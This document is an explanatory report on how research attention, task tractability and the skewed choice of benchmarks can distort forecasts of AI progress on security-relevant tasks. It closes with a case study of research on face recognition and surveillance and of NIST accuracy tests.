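# How research attention and tractability shape measured AI progress on security-relevant tasks

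## Why fast progress on well-studied tasks can mislead a forecast

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Measured progress is the change over time in the best published score on a benchmark or experiment. Governments, companies and security researchers follow these scores because some of the tasks are security-relevant, meaning that automating them would help someone attack, defend, watch or manipulate people or systems. Examples include recognising a face in a crowd and finding a flaw in a program. Five years of rising scores on one such task can mislead forecasters into expecting that the trend will continue and that other security-relevant tasks will improve in the same way.

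*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave a reason to distrust that last step. The report looked about five years ahead at how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. On ImageNet, a benchmark in which a system has to name what a photograph shows, the best systems had gone from about 70% correct to 98% in roughly half a decade, passing the human score of 95%. Synthetic images of faces, crude only a few years earlier, had become hard to tell from photographs. Much of robotics, however, had changed far less over the decade. The report cautioned that the link between popular tasks and rapid progress may mean less than it seems to, because the popular tasks are "often widely studied in the first place because they are particularly tractable".

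The warning depends on research attention and tractability. Research attention is the effort spent on a task, measured in researchers, papers, money, computing power or hours of tuning. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of effort yields with the methods available at the time. For example, a task on which ten people make large gains in a year is more tractable than one on which a thousand people make none.

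A benchmark score can rise while the model stays the same, because it depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, multiple attempts and computing budget. Percentage scores also have a maximum. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, and after that the curve stays flat even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Some researchers therefore use the time horizon, which has no built-in maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

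### What makes a task tractable

Brundage and colleagues offered forecasters four signs of a promising task:

- a perfect mathematical model or simulation of the task exists;
- short-term signals of progress are available;
- there is abundant data on people doing the task successfully;
- the solution needs no broad model of the world, or "common sense".

The report treats these features as alternatives, so a task can look promising if it has only one. The board game Go has most of them, because a computer can simulate the game exactly, people have recorded a great many good games, and knowledge of the outside world doesn't help. In 2018, robotic work in an unfamiliar kitchen had very few of them. The list is only a rule of thumb, but a forecaster can apply it before anyone has published a score, so the judgment does not depend on past gains.

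In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei (2025) argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years. Verifiability matters because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries something, receives a score and adjusts towards whatever scored well. The method needs a check that runs quickly and very many times. Wei considers a task verifiable if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. He also thinks AI is further ahead in the digital world than in the physical one because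 each digital trial is faster.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei observes, a benchmark with slow or noisy checks would struggle to become popular. Tasks that are hard to verify therefore barely appear in the record, so we can't tell from it how AI would have done on them. Wei also calls the relationship between verifiability and AI progress "proportional", but nobody has measured it that precisely.

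Verifiability isn't fixed either. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of test cases does much the same for a program, but somebody has to write them, so some of what looks like natural tractability is the result of earlier effort. Security-relevant tasks vary widely in how easy they are to check. A computer can immediately confirm whether a system matched a face to the right identity, while finding out whether a message changed somebody's mind takes an experiment on people.

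### Four explanations for one pattern

If the tasks with the most research attention also show the largest gains, at least four mechanisms could explain the pattern. They imply different results when effort moves to a neglected task.

The plainest explanation for fast progress on well-studied tasks is that effort causes gains. More people try more ideas, tune them for longer and train larger models. If this were the only explanation, scores on a neglected task would start to rise once somebody funded the work, and a flat curve until then would be poor evidence that the task is hard. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives some support to that reading of flat curves. It maps 3,765 benchmarks for computer vision and language, and notes that a best score can stall because researchers have lost interest,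 as well as because the technology has stopped improving or the benchmark has hit its ceiling. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results at three or more points in time, so about half had too little data to draw much of a curve.

People may instead choose tasks because they are tractable, which is the mechanism in the 2018 warning. Researchers need publishable results and companies need working products, so both choose tasks where current methods succeed. If so, money spent on a neglected task will produce less progress than one would expect from the popular tasks.

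Early gains can also attract researchers to a task that is no easier than similar ones, and their work produces further gains. Image classification attracted intense research from 2013, earlier than most other tasks, and Ott and colleagues attribute this to the early success on it of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Deep learning may have succeeded there first because the task suited it, so the example does not cleanly separate the effect of early gains from that of tractability. Established benchmarks also tend to stay popular. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, describes "path dependencies", in which dominant benchmarks reinforce certain methods and goals and stifle others. Across all the vision datasets that Ott and colleagues examined, the most popular 5% appeared in as many papers as the other 95%.

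The pattern can also come from the supply of benchmarks, because people build them where scoring is easy. A hard task without a benchmark has no progress curve, so it never counts as a case of slow progress. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser) to occupations in the United States. The benchmarks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark builders favour fields where instructions are easy to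 write and success is easy to verify.

Benchmarks remain skewed toward easily graded tasks because alternatives, such as tasks with hard-to-grade outputs, take more time and money to build. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that have easily graded answers and that human experts can do in a few hours and still do better than AI. By May 2026, AI systems had saturated many benchmarks of this type.

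All four mechanisms probably operate at once in most fields. Simple arithmetic shows how large an error the hidden role of tractability and the uneven supply of benchmarks can each cause in a forecast.

### When effort gets the credit for tractability

Imagine a forecaster who plots gain against effort for a large number of tasks and fits a regression, the straight line that lies closest to the points. The slope of the line is the average rise in gain for one more unit of effort, and the forecaster takes it for the return on effort. Let the true relations be:

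gain = 1 × effort + 2 × tractability

effort = tractability + an independent part

The independent part covers everything other than tractability that affects effort, such as fashion, a grant or a free dataset. Tractability and the independent part each have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average), and neither helps to predict the other. On a given task, one more unit of effort causes one more unit of gain.

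The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two quantities, a measure of how far they move together, divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Effort has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Its covariance with gain is 4, with 1 × 2 coming from effort itself and 2 × 1 from tractability. The slope is therefore 4 ÷ 2 = 2, twice the true effect. A task with one unit more effort than average is typically also half a unit more tractable. Tractability counts double in the formula for gain, so that half unit adds a full unit of gain that the effort did not produce.

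Statisticians call this confounding. More data of the same kind does not remove it, so the slope would still be 2 with a million tasks. The error shrinks when effort follows tractability less closely. If the part of effort that is independent of tractability had a variance of 9, the slope would fall to 1.2.

For another task whose effort researchers chose in the usual way, a slope of 2 predicts the gain correctly on average, because high effort is then a sign of tractability. It overestimates the gain when effort increases for some other reason, such as an army or a criminal market wanting a particular task automated however hard it is. Security planners have good reason to ask about such cases, where a forecaster would expect two units of gain for each unit of effort but see only one.

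A similar problem affects estimates of progress in AI algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2024) used records of language models' error and computing power over time to estimate how fast the underlying algorithms improve. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that such data omit part of an algorithm's quality, and that developers may take that quality into account when choosing how much computing power to use. If better algorithms get larger training runs than others in the same year, the estimate attributes some of their effect to computing power and understates algorithmic progress; if they get smaller runs, it overstates progress. Most data on research effort likewise omit tractability, so any statistical estimate of the returns to that effort could be biased too.

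### When benchmarks cover mostly the tractable tasks

Selection bias is the error that arises when the tasks measured differ systematically from the tasks the forecast is about. It needs no mistake in any single benchmark. Take 100 security-relevant tasks, of which 30 are tractable and 70 are hard:

| | Tasks | True gain per year | Tasks with a benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | 30 | 20 points | 24 |
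| Hard | 70 | 5 points | 7 |

The 31 benchmarks show an average gain of (24 × 20 + 7 × 5) ÷ 31 = 16.6 points a year, while the true average over all the tasks is (30 × 20 + 70 × 5) ÷ 100 = 9.5. The benchmark average is about three quarters too high, even though each benchmark is accurate for its own task, because tractable tasks make up 77% of the benchmarks but only 30% of all tasks. Using 16.6 to forecast progress on a task without a benchmark leads to an even larger error. The 69 unmeasured tasks gain 6.3 points a year on average, so the forecast would be about ten points too high on average. A forecaster who knew what share of each group had benchmarks could correct the average by reweighting.

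The numbers are invented, but Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had found the effect in real records before the 2018 report. One domain was Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Programs for this problem improved by 5 to 15% a year in regular competitions, but retrospective surveys using problems chosen after the fact showed significantly faster progress. Grace also expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly where the measures guide the work, and concluded that progress on well-defined metrics tends to overstate the progress people care about.

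Rates of progress can vary widely between tasks. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) examines how much faster programs for 118 algorithm problems become when they may return a nearly correct answer. About 85 to 90% of the problems show no noticeable speed-up, while several show gains of more than 1,000% a year. These are classical computing problems and not direct evidence about AI, but anyone who sampled only the best-known successes would greatly overestimate typical progress.

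Grace points out that an optimistic sample still represents the high end of progress well, provided that readers treat it as the high end. A defender who has to prepare for whichever attack improves fastest may care more about the high end than the average. The 16.6 figure is misleading when someone applies it to a specific task of unknown tractability.

### When spillover makes the benchmarks too low

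A benchmark average can also understate progress if the unmeasured tasks gain more than the measured ones. In the example above, the 69 tasks without a benchmark would have to gain an average of more than 16.6 points a year. This is most likely to happen through spillover, which is progress on a task that comes from work on general-purpose models or on other tasks. Developers train general-purpose models, such as large language models, for many tasks at once. Brundage and colleagues allowed for spillover in 2018, when they described the techniques behind the recent gains as often quite general and said that competence at a wider variety of security-relevant tasks would not be surprising.

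Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI ranked models by score on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. In a related analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one general component accounts for about half of the variance in scores. These results make spillover between tasks plausible, but a rank correlation shows only that the same models lead on both tasks, and the two tasks could still improve at very different speeds. The calculation also covers only tasks that already have benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a test from November 2026 in which the institute gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard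 for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of general capability.

In security, the most prominent claim of spillover was made in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model from the AI company Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own report, states that the company did not explicitly train the model for its security skills and attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and found it better at cyber tasks than earlier models. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The tests confirm the gain but don't show what caused it, and computer security was not a neglected subject by then.

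*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay published four days after the announcement, accepts that the improvement is probably dramatic but suggests that it came more from explicit and serious reinforcement learning than from a research breakthrough or a larger scale of initial training. Outsiders cannot inspect the training to check this. If it did include security tasks, much of the gain came from effort inside the company that a count of published papers would not capture.

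## Research effort and benchmark gains across vision and language tasks

Testing the 2018 warning requires measuring both the effort behind a task and the gain. Tamay Besiroglu measured both for machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different people who published on a subject, and gain by the best scores on accepted benchmarks, such as accuracy at classifying a standard set of images. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of innovation research in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, reports that the thesis used 56 measures of progress for computer vision alone. The number of vision researchers grew roughly tenfold, but progress did not visibly speed up. The same held for language processing and for machine learning on graphs (data in the form of linked points, such as a social network).

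Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. If ten times as many people produce the same rate of progress, productivity has fallen by 90%. The extra researchers may still have achieved a lot, since progress might have slowed without them. But gains in these fields did not accelerate in step with the number of researchers.

The thesis extended a comparison that *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) had made for other industries. The paper divides research spending by researchers' wages to get an effective number of researchers. In semiconductors, that number has grown nearly 20-fold since 1971, while progress has held steady at about 35% a year. For corn and soybeans, research grew sixfold on a broad definition and more than 20-fold on a narrow one, but yields rose no faster than before. Research productivity held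 up for long periods in wheat and cotton, where a constant amount of research kept yields growing steadily.

One objection is that researchers pursue goals that the chosen measure ignores. Crop scientists also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may not show up in an average year's yield. But according to What's New Under the Sun, the share of corn research aimed at yield would have had to fall by 83 to 95% to explain the whole decline, which seems too much. The objection is stronger for machine learning. Ott and colleagues sampled 365 papers that cited a benchmark dataset and found that only 14 reported a new best score, so most of the researchers in an author count probably aren't the ones raising the best scores. This doesn't bias the estimate if the share who do is constant, but a share that fell as the field grew would look just like falling productivity.

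Another objection is that steady progress can look like a slowdown when expressed as a percentage. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10% to a stock of ten recipes but only 1% to a stock of a hundred, even though inventing recipes has become no harder. Gains in percentage points on a benchmark also have to shrink as scores approach the maximum, however productive the researchers are.

### A formula for the return on research

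Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate such returns with a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

A is performance or efficiency, for example how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing power. R is research input. The other three symbols are constants that the researcher has to estimate from data:

- θ sets the overall level of productivity, so a more tractable task has a higher θ;
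- β describes how quickly progress gets harder as A rises;
- λ describes how much extra research speeds things up at a given moment.

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises it by only 41%, for example because people duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0, research input makes no difference. In the cook's case, β = 1 and R is constant, so A rises by the same amount every year and its percentage growth falls.

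The ratio λ/β gives the growth that research can sustain in the long run. For A to grow at a constant rate, the product A^(−β) · R^λ has to stay constant. Growth in A lowers the product by β times A's growth rate, and growth in R raises it by λ times R's growth rate. The two balance when:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Each 1% of growth in research input therefore sustains λ/β per cent of growth in A. If λ/β is 0.5, a field whose research input grows by 10% a year can keep improving by 5% a year. If research input stops growing and β is above zero, the growth rate of A falls towards zero.

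The balance also suggests a quick estimate of λ/β, which is A's growth rate divided by R's. For total factor productivity in the United States, a measure of how much output the economy gets from its labour, capital and other inputs, Bloom and his co-authors put β at about 3.1. They assumed that λ was 1, so the ratio was about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues fitted the formula to the same data without that assumption and got a ratio of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect.

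Both series rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data held about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. The same problem arises for any benchmark whose score climbs steadily while its field grows. The data may then give a good estimate of the ratio of the two growth rates but little evidence that effort caused the gain.

### Chess and four other fields

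Computer chess provides better data because its research input went up and down. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day as research input. They converted the program's gains in strength between 2013 and 2024 into an equivalent saving in computing power, which gave them 255 data points.

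The estimate of λ/β was 0.825 (standard error 0.15). With λ at 0.392, doubling the number of tests would make progress about 31% faster at first. Each doubling of efficiency makes later progress about 28% slower for the same number of tests, given a β of 0.476. There is also reasonable evidence that the number of tests affects progress, since a result this strong would be unlikely if λ were zero (p = 0.004).

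Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, so the quick estimate here is 2.4, about three times the fitted value. This is partly because of a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate board positions with a small neural network. A count of chess tests does not include earlier research on neural networks. Erdil and colleagues list such spillovers from neighbouring fields among the inputs that are easy to miss.

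They had only one long-run rate of improvement for each of four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (measured by how few trials a system needs), solvers for the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints. They measured effort in each field by the number of different authors who had published on it. They started with a wide range of possible values for λ/β, from 0.03 to 37.5 at 90% probability, and used each field's rate of improvement to narrow it.

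| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every (implied) | λ/β: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6 years | 10 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

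The intervals overlap too much to show that research was more productive in one field than in another. They also depend on the formula being right, which nobody can check against a single data point.

The doubling times for authors are calculated from the paper's quick estimates. In vision, for instance, efficiency doubled in 9 months and grew 1.45 times as fast as the number of authors, so the number of authors doubled in about 13 months (1.45 × 9). The four fields rank in the same order by growth in authors as by growth in efficiency. This resembles the pattern behind the 2018 warning, but four fields measured over different periods are a tiny sample, and the ranking would be the same whether growth in authors caused the efficiency gains or followed them. The vision count was also limited to papers that dealt with deep learning, and a narrow count in a new field tends to grow fast because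 it starts from almost nothing.

The figure for SAT solvers depends heavily on which problems are used to measure output. The quick estimate of 4.17 uses a two-year doubling time, or growth of 41% a year. That doubling time is inferred from the usual two-year doubling for hardware and a paper which found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Using Grace's competition figures of 5 to 15% a year, with the same growth in authors, would lower the estimate to between 0.6 and 1.7, which would make the field look ordinary rather than exceptionally productive. The two sets of figures cover different periods, so the lower range isn't a correction.

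### When researchers follow promise

All these estimates assume that factors outside the field determine research input. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead depend on "how promising the area of research seems at the moment", but they don't correct for this problem, which economists call endogeneity. Here it is the same as the tractability problem, because a promising area is one where researchers expect a given amount of effort to yield a lot.

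Taking logarithms of the formula makes the error visible:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log R

Researchers who fit this equation usually treat θ as constant. Suppose people move into a field when it becomes more tractable, so that θ is typically 0.3% higher whenever R is 1% higher. The estimate of λ then includes the effect of the change in θ. If the true λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the estimated λ is 0.7, and the estimated λ/β is 1.4 instead of 0.8 (assuming the estimate of β is unaffected). The fit can also understate the return to effort if, for example, a company adds staff to a problem whenever progress stalls, so that effort is highest when θ is lowest.

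Following a single field over time solves part of the problem. If vision has always been more tractable than robotics, each field has its own θ, and the lasting difference between them biases neither estimate. Only changes in tractability over time bias the estimates, as when deep learning began to work on images and researchers then moved into vision. Lasting differences can still bias comparisons between fields. Forecasts that apply the ratio from chess to a neglected task can also be biased, because the new task may have a different β and λ as well as a different θ.

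The usual remedy is an instrument, something that changes research input and affects progress only through that change. A funding scheme that chose its subjects by lottery would be a good one. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess but found none that had enough data and was convincingly independent of how promising the work seemed. Without one, the 0.825 describes how tests and progress moved together in Stockfish, and an outside sponsor who paid for more tests might not get the same result.

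### Who sets records, and when

Counting authors also assumes that every author contributes equal effort. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) traced about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the people and institutions that produced them. They grouped researchers into communities using more than shared authorship, and compared how often each community improved the best score. Communities that persevered, spanned several institutions and mixed different kinds of institution were more likely to do so. Ott and colleagues, summarising the same study, describe the leading communities as mostly American or Asian universities working with large technology companies.

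A hundred newcomers and a hundred members of such a community would therefore count as the same effort but probably produce different gains. It is unclear, though, whether perseverance causes success or results from it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results do not extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected, so those results can't establish whether a determined group would do equally well on a neglected one.

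Benchmark scores can rise unevenly even when research effort is steady. Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 curves of best scores on vision and language benchmarks by shape, using only curves with at least five entries over at least a year. About 43% resembled continuous growth, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed nearly flat before a burst. An automatic clustering method produced the groups, so their boundaries are rough. Still, a forecaster who assumed that flat scores would stay flat would have missed the later jumps in roughly a fifth of the curves.

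Some of these bursts may have come from work on other tasks. Ott and colleagues point out that during the rapid progress in vision, researchers applied convolutional networks, which had succeeded on images, to classifying text. Later, transformers, which came from language processing, proved useful for images. In a formula fitted only to the authors in the field that borrowed the method, the gain would appear as a sudden, unexplained rise in θ.

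The study's maps of vision tasks showed no simple relation between how intensively researchers worked on a benchmark and how it progressed. But the maps are better evidence of when progress happened than of how large it was, because they express each improvement as a share of the total gain between the first and last recorded scores. The improvements on every benchmark therefore add up to 100%, whether accuracy rose by two points or by fifty.

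The data, which came from a public collection of benchmark results called Papers With Code, also has large gaps. From a sample of 365 papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that the collection held only about a third of all new best scores. Missing results matter most for rarely used benchmarks, where two or three unrecorded papers could make a benchmark with rising scores look abandoned.

To see why some datasets become popular, the study compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that few papers had used, all with first results in 2018. Of the popular datasets, 35% had launched with their own public leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones had. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Popular datasets also served more types of task, but being part of a competition made no clear difference. The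 sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but it suggests that attention depends on convenience and prestige as well as tractability. A benchmark that is popular because of a famous author is better evidence of the effect of effort, as distinct from tractability, than one that is popular because it is easy. Leaderboards are less useful for separating the two, since they are simplest to run where scoring is automatic.

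Popular benchmarks can also fail to cover what people need most. In a separate study that Ott and colleagues describe, members of the group compared the available medical benchmarks with the tasks that clinicians most wanted AI to take over. They found no benchmarks for the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administrative work.

### What predicts saturation

If attention drives gains, the most popular benchmarks should saturate sooner than others of the same age. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, provide a rough test of this. They recorded 14 properties of 60 text benchmarks for language models and gave each benchmark a saturation index between 0 and 1. The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the statistical noise in that gap:

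index = exp(−(gap ÷ noise)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated on average, but much of this association reflected their age. Once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). Citation growth and the number of appearances in companies' technical reports had even weaker links to saturation. In a regression that included all the properties, age and test set size had the most consistent effects.

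This is some evidence against a strong effect of popularity, but 60 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate one. The selection rules also made an effect harder to detect. Most of the benchmarks were included because they were widely cited or appeared in at least five company reports, so truly neglected ones were missing and the comparison was mostly between popular and very popular benchmarks. Controlling for age may also remove part of the effect of effort, because people have had more years to tune models against older benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this accumulated exposure is why older benchmarks are more saturated. The simple trend with age was weak and not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old.

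The effect of test size comes partly from how the index is defined. More test questions mean less noise, so the same gap between models produces a lower index. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on a benchmark with 400 questions, the index is 0.96, or very high saturation. With 6,400 questions and the same scores, it would be 0.85, one category lower. The larger test is better at telling models apart, but the lower index would not mean that the models are less capable of the task.

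A benchmark can be saturated even if AI hasn't mastered the task. Five leading models could all score about 30% and still produce a high saturation index, because the index measures how tightly the scores cluster. Akhtar and colleagues call this kind of low plateau stagnation, and note that a new kind of model may end it. Security planners therefore need the scores as well as the index, since models clustered at 30% and models clustered at 98% would give an attacker very different capabilities.

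Keeping the test questions private did not appear to delay saturation, although only eight of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. This fits the idea that a task's inherent difficulty matters more than whether its test questions are private, but expert-written benchmarks may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Why counting authors stopped working

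Author counts were a reasonable measure of effort when the people improving a task's scores were also the ones publishing on it. The counts in Besiroglu's thesis and the four-field comparison all end by 2022. General-purpose models have since weakened the link between publishing and score gains, because a company can train one model and report its results on dozens of benchmarks, including some on which its staff have never published.

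Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) find in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparison of AI models has mostly moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where builders highlight results on benchmarks they have selected. A company may announce a record on a task without naming anyone who worked on it or stating how much computing power it used, so a count of publishing authors would miss this work.

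Gains could spread between tasks even before language models became dominant. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web material to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Work on ImageNet had thus identified the best designs for ImageNot, even though no research community had spent years refining designs for that dataset. Accuracy figures do not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets.

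In Epoch AI's comparison of today's models, rankings were broadly similar even between benchmarks in different categories. If models differed mainly because of task-specific effort, their rankings would probably diverge more, since developers would lead on the tasks they had worked on most. This similarity suggests that much of the difference between models comes from factors that help on many tasks at once, such as more computing power or better general training. It could also arise if the richest developers put more specific effort into every task.

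Erdil and colleagues warned that a researcher can define the input too narrowly or too broadly. General-purpose models make that choice much harder. For a security-relevant task, a narrow count would cover the people who publish on it. Counting everyone who builds or trains the models, and their computing power, would give the same total for every task, so it could not explain why some improve faster than others. A good measure would add task-specific work, such as collecting training data or time spent on elicitation, to a share of the general effort. Nobody outside the companies can observe most of these amounts, and there is no obvious way to set the share.

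Dividing gains by the narrow count can produce absurd results. Suppose that a thousand people publish on one task and ten on another, and that a new general-purpose model raises the best score on both by 20 points. The gain per author is then 0.02 points on the popular task and 2 points on the neglected one, so the neglected task looks a hundred times as tractable, even if none of its ten researchers contributed to the gain. A funder who relied on that ratio would expect a hundred extra researchers to raise the score by 200 points, although the maximum score is 100.

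## Face recognition: heavy research and large gains

Face recognition is a good first case because researchers have counted its papers separately from the rest of computer vision, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested its accuracy for many years. The task received a lot of research attention and was highly tractable.

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) measured research attention in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They used one language model to pick out the computer vision papers from more than 100 million publications, and a second, which they had trained on data from Papers With Code, to extract research tasks from titles and abstracts. After merging synonyms, they counted six tasks that can help someone watch a population: recognising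 faces, following a person from camera to camera (re-identification), recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system.

Between 2015 and 2019, about 14,000 of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers, or 5.5%, dealt with at least one of these tasks. Face recognition was the most common, with over a thousand papers in 2019, but it grew unusually slowly. Papers on re-identification quadrupled, from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019. Crowd analysis and spoofing detection also grew by more than 30% a year, but reached only 189 and 83 papers, respectively.

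Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 36% of the surveillance papers in 2015 and 42% in 2019. Over the whole period, they wrote 39% of the face recognition papers, according to ID Tech Wire's *China Outpaces West Surveillance Research, Report Suggests*, and 56% of the re-identification papers. This lead came mostly from the size of China's computer vision field. Surveillance tasks appeared in 6% of Chinese vision papers, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7 to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The models handled only English, so the count probably understates China's share.

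Whether 5.5% is a lot depends on the comparison. Surveillance was the most common applied area among the hundred most frequent vision tasks, but general-purpose tasks such as object detection appeared in about half of all vision papers. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* describes an analysis that used a broader definition and found that most computer vision research focuses on detecting people. That analysis covered papers from one long-running conference and the patents that cite them. Acharya and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately left out techniques that serve surveillance and many other purposes equally well.

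A paper count also misses most of the work inside companies, which write nearly all the algorithms that NIST tests. Forty-five developers took part in NIST's one-to-many test in 2018. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that the total had passed 100 by February 2023.

### How NIST measures accuracy

In a one-to-many search, an algorithm compares one photograph with a gallery, a database of photographs of known people. It converts each photograph into a set of numbers and calculates a similarity score for each comparison. The operator can set a threshold, and the system then returns only people whose photographs score at or above it.

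A false negative, or miss, happens when the person is in the gallery but the search fails to return them. A false positive happens when the person isn't in the gallery but the search returns somebody. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more misses, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

The right balance depends on the use. Detectives with one crime scene photograph can do without a threshold and look through the 50 most similar faces. A licensing office that checks tens of thousands of applicants a day for duplicate identities doesn't have the staff to review that many faces for each applicant, so it needs a high threshold.

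### The gains since 2010

In 2018 NIST exactly repeated a test from October 2013, which searched a gallery of 1.6 million people, mostly using police mugshots. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, compared the best algorithms from the two years:

| What counts as a miss | Best in 2013 | Best in June 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right person is not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
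| The right person is not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| The right person scores below a threshold that allows 0.1% false positives | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

Misses in the first row halved about every 13 months. With the strict threshold they halved about every 22 months, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the intended use. Progress was much slower between 2010 and 2013. The technology company NEC, which had the best algorithm of 2013, cut its misses by about 30% over that period, a rate that would halve them roughly every six years. Other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. The later gains were widespread, and by 2018 at least 28 developers had beaten NEC's 2013 algorithm.

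NIST also introduced a larger and harder set of photographs in 2018. The best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches of a gallery of 12 million people. When the threshold allowed only 0.1% false positives, the lowest miss rate was 10.7%.

Later results are harder to compare with these because NIST (2021) removed unsuitable images, such as profile views and pictures of faces on T-shirts, which lowered the miss rate of every algorithm. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, published before Expo 2025 in Osaka, reports an error rate of 0.07% for NEC with 12 million mugshots. Part of the improvement on 2018 may come from the removal of unsuitable images.

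In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French developer, announced that it had ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios. It claimed to make over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa photographs with border photographs. The announcement doesn't give the error rates, and a 40% cut could mean a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%. NIST had suspended its tests in the summer of 2025, partly to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

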